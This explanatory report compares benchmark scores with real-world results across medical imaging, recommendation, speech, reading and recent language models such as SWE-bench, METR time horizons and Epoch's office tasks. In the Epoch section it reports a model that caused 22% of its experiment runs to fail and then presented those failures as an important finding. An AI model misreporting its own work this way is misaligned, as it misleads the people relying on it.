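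Some developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from adults and their comparison X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. A model could score very well by telling adults from children. Others used public collections that contained copies of the same images, so some test images might also have been in the training data. The review shows that the models' high scores were not a good reason for hospitals to use them, though it doesn't prove that every model would have failed in a hospital.

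### Two generations of mammography software

Software for reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, was widely used long before deep learning. US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system in 1998. It looked for features that engineers had chosen, such as tiny specks of calcium, and marked suspicious spots. A radiologist read the mammogram first, then checked the marks before making a final decision. In tests on old mammograms, the software had marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, began paying extra for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

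Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 clinics in three states, seven of which had installed computer-aided detection software. In those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain the change.

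Radiologists might have needed time to get used to the marks made by computer-aided detection software, and the software later improved. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) therefore examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. There was still no sign that the software helped after a decade of use. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same.

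False marks probably explain much of this. Suppose five women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software puts two false marks on each woman's mammogram. The radiologist has to dismiss 2,000 false marks to benefit from a handful of correct ones. Someone who does this all day may start dismissing the correct ones too. The early tests measured how many cancers the software marked, but not how radiologists would respond to the marks.

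*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results of a Swedish trial of newer software. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, a neural network first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or medium scores, and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made every decision.

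| | Older software in the US | AI in the Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Searched for features chosen by engineers | Neural network trained on mammograms |
| Workflow | One radiologist, who then checked the marks | One or two radiologists, depending on the risk score |
| Comparison | Usually one radiologist without software | Two radiologists without software |
| Evidence | Records from clinics already using it | Randomised trial |
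| Sensitivity with the software | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| Sensitivity without it | 87.3% | 73.8% |

The two columns come from different countries and screening programmes, so only comparisons within each column are meaningful. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI without raising more false alarms, and interim results had also shown that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The older software only added work, because the radiologist had to read the whole mammogram and then examine the software's marks.

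The Swedish result is much more trustworthy than the US ones because the trial randomly assigned which women got AI. The US clinics that bought the older software may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. The Swedish trial tested the better technology and the new workflow together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

The rise in sensitivity also needs some care. The trial calculated it as

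sensitivity = (cancers found at screening) / (cancers found at screening + cancers diagnosed between screenings)

Screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it, and the rest were diagnosed between screenings. Most of the gain came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of these were probably dangerous tumours caught early, but others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them would not help. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better sign of what screening missed. They fell by 12%, from 93 to 82, too small a difference to rule out chance. The trial showed that reading with AI was no worse by this measure and took radiologists far less work, but it hasn't yet shown whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

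## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, a system scored well on a test and then fell short in some way, but for different reasons.

| Case | What the developers scored | What people wanted | Main cause of the gap | Who found it | Has it narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | Error in predicted star ratings | Recommendations that customers enjoy | Wrong proxy metric, plus engineering cost | Netflix | Partly, after tests on customers |
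| Google Flu Trends | Match with past flu figures | Current flu levels | Changes in how people searched | Google, the CDC and outside researchers | Yes, in outside models that learn from each new CDC report |
| ImageNet classifiers | Labels for web photographs | Recognising objects in any photograph | Distribution shift | University and company researchers | Partly, with more varied training data |
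| Face recognition | Pairs of news photographs | Finding one person among millions | A harder task, poor pictures and police procedure | Vendors, NIST and people wrongly arrested | Partly, with better software and stricter arrest rules |
| Speech recognition | Word errors on telephone calls | Accurate transcripts of any speech | Distribution shift | University and company researchers | Mostly for close speech, much less for distant speech |
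| Reading comprehension | Matches with workers' answers about Wikipedia | Correct answers from any document | Distribution shift | University researchers | Partly, with better models |
| Watson for Oncology | Agreement with doctors | Better treatment | Wrong proxy metric | Hospitals, IBM staff and journalists | No evidence that it did |
| Medical image readers and risk scores | Accuracy on past images and records | Earlier or better diagnosis | Workflow, left-out patients and shortcuts | Google's researchers and hospital researchers | Partly, with retrained models and new workflows |

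How easily people could find a gap between benchmark results and performance in real use depended largely on whether they had correct answers to check against. Researchers could compare flu estimates with official figures and sepsis alerts with hospital records. Cancer treatment had no comparable set of correct answers, and some of the most damaging evidence about Watson for Oncology came from IBM's internal slides.

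### Overfitting and distribution shift

Adaptive overfitting explains little wherever researchers have measured it. The Netflix winners did almost as well on the secret ratings as on the leaderboard, and the best models on ImageNet and SQuAD mostly stayed the best on new data. Recht and colleagues also made a new test for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15%, but the better models again lost less.

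Researchers had expected more overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle contests in which entries did worse on a final, unused test set than on the one behind the public leaderboard, and called this clear evidence of overfitting. But it relied on individual contests and forum discussions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes the later study of about a hundred contests, which found little overfitting.

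One reason may be that tests with many categories are harder to overfit, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. On a yes-or-no test with 50,000 items, random guesses typically score within about 0.2 percentage points of 50%, and a developer could raise the score by combining the sets of guesses that happened to do best. With 1,000 equally common categories, random scores vary by only about 0.01 points, so combining the best guesses gains much less.

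*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning on the test set is still common and warns that differences between published methods can come purely from overfitting or randomness. Overfitting may therefore determine which of two nearly equal models ranks first, but it's a poor explanation for a 14-point drop on Reddit posts. Google Flu Trends comes closest to being an exception, because a search through 50 million queries could easily pick up chance matches. Even there, Google chose the queries using its training data, not by repeatedly scoring them on the test set.

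Distribution shift explains most of the drop for photographs, speech and reading. The evidence is clearest for reading, because Miller and colleagues changed the source of the passages and kept almost everything else the same. In speech recognition tests using simulated rooms, heavy noise led to about nine times as many errors as speech close to the microphone, with the same sentences and voices.

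Models with better scores usually did better on the new data too, though this sometimes failed to hold for practical tasks such as sorting wildlife photographs. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) found that, for some of those tasks, training on altered copies of the pictures helped when a better network design did not.

### One problem or several

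All eight cases can be seen as the same mistake, in which the developers tested what was easy to collect and score, and then they or the press described the result as if it covered the whole job. The shared remedy is to try the system where people will use it and measure the outcome they care about. This would probably have exposed the gap in every case, but it wouldn't have identified what to fix.

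If each system had been as accurate in use as on its test, the gaps for photographs, speech and reading would have disappeared. The gaps for Netflix and Watson for Oncology would have remained, because star ratings and agreement with doctors were poor proxies for what those systems were meant to achieve.

Better accuracy wouldn't have fixed much of what went wrong in clinics and police stations. The Thai clinics had trouble with the photographs that the eye-screening program rejected, not with those it accepted, and the Detroit police relied too heavily on a search result.

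The cases needed different remedies. More varied training data helped with photographs and speech, but it would not have made star ratings a better guide to what people watch. Detroit changed its rules for arrests but not its software. The cases therefore look more like several problems than one, though all of them went unnoticed because nobody had tested the whole job.

Some systems had more than one problem. Epic's sepsis model relied on a shortcut and also sent too many false alerts. Changes in how people searched hurt Google Flu Trends, and its developers had also judged it by correlation, a poor measure of accuracy.

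### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can behave differently on new data, as the two versions of XLNet did on newspaper articles. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace this to underspecification, which means that a training procedure could produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test. The developer can't tell these models apart by their scores, so gets one of them more or less by chance.

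Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at a daily rate of

growth rate = β − 1/D

where β is how many people each infected person infects per day, and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early figures reveal only the growth rate. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, it is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 again. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but in the first, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak, and in the second, under 5%.

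D'Amour and colleagues then looked for underspecification in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets random details of training such as the network's starting values. The researchers tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, artificially degraded versions, and ObjectNet's photographs of household objects.

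| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical copy's score was from the average, was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its score on pixelated ones.

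Underspecification explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy, though. All 50 copies did badly on ObjectNet, and the differences between them were tiny compared with the drop they shared. Underspecification matters more to someone choosing between two models with equal scores, or replacing a model with a retrained version.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a program that reads retinal photographs, differing only in chance details. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from that camera, but the small sample didn't seem to explain the difference. A clinic whose type of camera was not in the training data would need to test the version it planned to install.

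### How often scores mislead

The eight cases can't show how often a good score fails to carry over to real use, because people remember most of them for what went wrong. Eight well-known failures could come from ten systems or ten thousand. The cases do show that each kind of failure can happen to a well-funded system with excellent results, even one that beats the human baseline.

A fairer estimate needs systems that were not chosen because they had failed. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. For 77 of the studies, they could directly compare the original results with an external validation. Performance fell by 6% on average, and individual results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop. In 78% of those studies, the drop was 10% or less.

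Yu, Mohajer and Eng examined 86 algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, over 80% did worse on outside data and 24% did substantially worse. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* gives the same percentages for a recent review and defines a substantial drop as more than 10%. The two reviews agree closely, perhaps because they cover some of the same studies. Their results suggest that a small drop is normal and that roughly a fifth to a quarter of these systems have a large one.

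A large drop in performance isn't always permanent. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers a program that finds signs of multiple sclerosis in brain scans. Its AUC on outside data rose from 0.836 to 0.933 when its developers added artificially generated scans to the training data.

These estimates may be too optimistic about real use. Only 31% of the studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed had any external validation, and researchers with bad results may not have published them. Only 13 of the 535 studies followed new patients. The rest used old records, which can't show problems such as a slow internet connection or a nurse ignoring alerts. Radiology may also differ from other fields, and nobody seems to have a comparable figure for all of machine learning.

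### Three successes that carried over

Some systems with excellent benchmark scores did work well in real use. In June 1996, US banks began using a neural network to read the amounts on cheques, and it went on to read millions of cheques a day. The same network had misread less than 1% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a well-known benchmark.

Banks considered a cheque reader worth buying if it could read half the cheques with an error rate below 1%, because clerks could handle the rest. In a test on 646 printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The eye-screening program in Thailand rejected a similar share of photographs, but each rejection meant sending a patient to another clinic rather than a cheque to a clerk.

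*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that Google put into its translation service that year. Researchers usually score translations by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. An extra stage of training raised the BLEU score for English to French from 40.35 to 41.16, but people who compared the translations rated them slightly lower, at 4.44 out of 6 instead of 4.46. Google therefore left that stage out of its tests for the live service. The Netflix Prize contestants had no way to check their metric against people's judgement as Google did.

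For those tests, people rated translations of 500 sentences for each of six pairings, such as English to Spanish. Google's existing system averaged 4.885 on that pairing, the new one 5.428 and human translators 5.504:

share of the gap closed = (5.428 − 4.885) / (5.504 − 4.885) ≈ 0.88

The share was about 60% or more for every pairing. Google described this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, although nobody had counted the errors. The sentences were also fairly simple and were taken individually from Wikipedia and news sites, so the ratings are weak evidence about long or difficult documents. But they directly compared the new system with the one customers were already using, and most of the eight cases lacked such a comparison.

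The third success is AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it entered CASP14, a contest on proteins whose shapes scientists had recently worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program.

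AlphaFold's accuracy carried over to 3,144 protein chains published after its training data ended. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. This is higher than the error in the CASP contest, but it was measured over whole chains, while CASP scored separate sections of a protein. CASP's organisers also choose difficult proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a newly published protein picked at random is usually easier to predict, so the contest was harder than much ordinary use.

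*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers have used the database of predictions, but this is the company's own figure and measures adoption, not benefit. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) provides better evidence. It finds that after the predictions came out, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins.

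Scientists kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, but they used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. By the end of the period studied, more than half of new structures with no close known relative began this way, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of the study. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early drug research on the newly predicted proteins had increased. AlphaFold's accuracy has helped basic science, but its effect on medicine is less certain.

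DeepMind also cites a study by Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. DeepMind supported that study. Hill and Stein mention separate evidence that highly productive scientists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so the program may not have caused the whole increase.

The developers of all three systems tested them on material close to what people would use them for, and users could often catch or work around mistakes. The cheque reader and AlphaFold also estimated how reliable each answer was, so people knew which to check. The eye-screening program also rejected photographs it couldn't read reliably, so that feature isn't enough by itself. The three successes, like the eight failures, were hand-picked, so they can't show which feature made the difference.

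## What the cases do and do not predict about language models

Most of the eight older systems did one job, but a single large language model can write code, answer medical questions and plan research. Good scores still don't guarantee good results. In a 2025 trial, language models working alone named a relevant illness in about 95% of test cases, while people who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%. In November 2026 the best public models could complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person more than 24 hours of work, but none met one research group's standard for its own employees. The evidence goes out of date quickly because developers replace their models every few months.

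### Test questions in the training data

Language models train on much of the web, where people often post benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call it contamination when test items get into the training data. Contamination can do more damage than adaptive overfitting, because the model may have memorised the answers.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems it has never seen, and a fifth of the problems on a test were in its training data. If it gets all of those right, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. A better model that solves 65% of new problems and has seen none of the test would rank below it.

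SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, is especially exposed to this because its 500 problems come from real open-source projects whose fixes have been online for years. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model receives the old code and a description of the problem. Its change must pass tests of the fix without breaking anything that worked before.

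In February 2026 OpenAI argued that contamination and badly designed tests had made the benchmark a poor measure of the best models, as Baker (2026) reports in *Passing tests are not enough*. OpenAI had reviewed 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in about 59% of them. That is around 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%.

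Contamination makes a model look better than it is, but faulty tests can have the opposite effect. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work just as well. A single score doesn't show which effect is larger.

Netflix avoided the problem in 2006 by keeping its final test set secret, and some makers of AI benchmarks now do the same. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (Linford, 2026) reports that one widely followed index had moved 60% of its tests out of public view by October 2026. Contamination probably doesn't explain most of the recent progress, since models have also improved rapidly on tests that include private tasks, such as those run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

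### Code that passes its tests but isn't accepted

SWE-bench Verified also uses a proxy metric, whether code passes tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, want code that passes the tests, is readable, and follows the project's conventions.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest from September 2025. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

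The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

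Some of the rejected changes were just untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. The models had only one try, while a human programmer would usually get comments and revise. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the faults, so the study is better evidence about first drafts than about the limits of the technology. It still suggests that a model that scores 60% may fix fewer than 60% of a company's bugs without help.

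### Human baselines for long tasks

METR is best known for its time horizons, which compare models with people by the length of the tasks they can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do each task so that METR can record how long it takes them. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

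Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

If a model had a horizon of eight hours and k were 1, it would complete 50% of tasks that take a person eight hours and 80% of those that take two hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can give the model a day's work and expect it to be finished.

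The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the code they work on. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers and says someone who knew the project would probably be faster. METR's time horizons therefore depend on the choice of people, as the human scores for ImageNet and SQuAD did.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. METR had averaged only successful human attempts, and accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an eight-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours. The rate of progress is much more certain than the level, because the time it takes for horizons to double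 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. On METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

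*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) included people who had to describe a problem and then act on the answer, unlike the automatic tests and the time horizons. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source that person liked.

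| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. Many left out important details when they described the symptoms. Sometimes the model mentioned the right condition, but the person didn't choose it. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these results, and neither did conversations in which another language model played the patient.

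This closely resembles the trouble at the Thai eye clinics, which often couldn't give the program good photographs. But the models in the trial all dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, which would help people who don't know which symptoms matter. The low score for choosing the right level of care was partly due to the models themselves, which got only 56.3% right even when given the full description.

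### Programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, according to METR, so the slowdown surprised experts as well as the programmers. The programmers' knowledge of their code probably explains part of the slowdown. Someone who has worked on a program for years may fix a bug faster than they could explain it to a model and check the answer.

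The result is now out of date. METR began another trial later in 2025, but reported in February 2026 that many programmers didn't want to do tasks without AI, and that some left out the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR thought AI was probably speeding people up by then, but couldn't say by how much. A tool can become so popular that researchers have trouble finding a control group, which rarely happened with the older systems.

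Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at a later stage of the work. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

One way this could happen is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose it takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Then

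new time / old time = 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

and a team can make 1/0.77, or about 1.3, releases in the time it used to need for one. The 36% is invented to fit, and the real reasons may be different. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find customers, and a programming benchmark scores none of this.

### A fixed test and a changing model

Language models are less likely to go out of date than Google Flu Trends or the British bank's loan rule, because developers replace them often. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of how fast models' abilities can change. In February 2026, one of the writers' colleagues at Epoch AI tried to automate his own tasks, and the models failed all of them. By October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch had partly automated that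 step.

Because language models are updated often, a hospital that tests a chatbot in March may be using a different model by September, one that has a higher average score but makes new mistakes. As with the two versions of XLNet, a buyer can't assume from the scores that an update is better at every task.

The standard for acceptable work may change too. METR points out that maintainers may become stricter or more lenient as models write more of the code they review.

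### Professional tasks in late 2026

Epoch AI's tests are among the most useful recent ones because they use work its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff mark each result against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% means they would be happy to automate the task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

Hong and colleagues count this as failure because they would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a manager who didn't know the subject could easily have believed it.

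In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models. None met the standard for employees, not even the two with the best scores on Epoch's own benchmark index.

The standard is demanding, though. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes that projects had already accepted. Epoch's 65% would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a typical employee's first draft. Epoch is also one small organisation with its own house style.

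The Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best agent of October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Several generations of models have come out since, so the figure is a poor guide to how well AI agents can do such work now.

### Reasons the older cases may be a poor guide

The argument from the older cases is weakest on distribution shift, because language models train on nearly every kind of text that people put online. Varied training data had already helped CLIP and Whisper handle unfamiliar material. Current chatbots have probably trained on text like the Reddit posts and product reviews that lowered reading programs' scores so much in 2020.

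METR also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several fields other than programming, although the horizons themselves differed greatly. This fits the older pattern in which better scores on one test usually came with better scores elsewhere, and it is stronger evidence because these fields differ more than two sets of photographs do.

People who use language models can also change how they work, whereas the nurses in Thailand mostly could not. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing tasks to AI agents. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used "skills", which are saved instructions for a complicated job. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that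 would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold.

Most of these researchers work for OpenAI, and the rest were its paid contractors. The figures also measure use rather than results, as did IBM's count of hospitals using Watson products. But IBM was selling to hospital managers, while many Codex users choose the tool themselves and can stop using it if it wastes their time. Rapid growth is therefore some evidence that people find Codex useful, even if METR's programmers showed how wrong people can be about how much a tool helps them.

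Newer benchmarks also look more like jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialist companies to create 206 tasks in fields including law, finance and chip design. They left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the best models to matter less, so a high overall score doesn't measure performance on office work in general. The overall score can also hide a weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

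AI companies' own research offers a test of usefulness that the older systems never had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase.

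Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up is also based partly on Epoch's index, which combines benchmark scores, so it suggests that language models are very useful for building models that score better on benchmarks. That is not quite the same as showing that those scores carry over to other work.

### The "growing chasm"

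The best argument that the older cases still apply comes from people who think AI will transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can verify and open-ended tasks whose results someone has to judge. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

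METR's November report gives similar evidence. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training methods offer a likely explanation. Much recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. It works best when a program can score the results. Developers of the older systems used easily scored tasks for testing, but developers of language models also use them for training. A benchmark of such tasks may therefore overstate a model's general ability even if the questions have not leaked.

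OpenAI's experience with its own agents partly supports this. A model can evidently do some research tasks that would take a person days and still fail about half of those that would take a few hours. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people still chose which ideas to pursue. Two months later, the company published results for everyday requests. Agents working without human help finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

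However, the same results don't fit neatly with the chasm between work a computer can check and work it can't. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, even though coding is supposed to be checkable. Knowledge of a large private system, or the difficulty of the particular tasks, may matter as much as whether a computer can mark the answer.

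*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such in-house results with 80% time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little trust, because METR did not measure those horizons directly and because employees decide which tasks to give the agents. But measurement error alone is unlikely to explain ratios this large, and METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work.

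Models may also catch up on open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, which suggests that they are behind there but still getting better.

Even a model that did every task well would need organisations to make use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they cite Epic's sepsis model in explaining why AI spreads slowly in risky fields. The comparison is sensible for hospitals but weaker for programming, where a mistake is often easy to undo and use has grown very quickly.

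### Which predictions have held

| Prediction from the older cases | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scores will overstate performance on the whole job | Held, for code, medical questions from the public and Epoch's office tasks |
| An automatic score will miss part of what people want | Held, in METR's review of code |
| People and workflow will limit the benefit | Held in the medical trial of 2025 and for software releases in 2026 |
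| Higher scores will usually mean better work elsewhere | Mostly held, with wide differences between fields |
| Repeated use of a public test will do little harm | Doubtful, because test questions can now leak into training data |
| A system will do badly on any kind of data it wasn't built for | Mostly failed for everyday text |
| A model will get worse as the world changes around it | Hardly tested, because developers replace models so soon |
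| Good scores won't ensure better long-term outcomes | Untested |

The prediction about unfamiliar data failed for everyday text, but it may still hold for a company's private software or records, which a model can't have seen in training. OpenAI's poor results on its own complex code are consistent with that, but they could have other causes.

Long-term outcomes are the largest gap in the evidence. The people in the medical trial were answering questions about invented patients, and the maintainers in METR's study were reviewing changes that nobody was going to install. Even the Swedish mammography trial couldn't yet show an effect on deaths. A similar trial of a chatbot would take years, and the developers would probably replace the model many times before the results came out.
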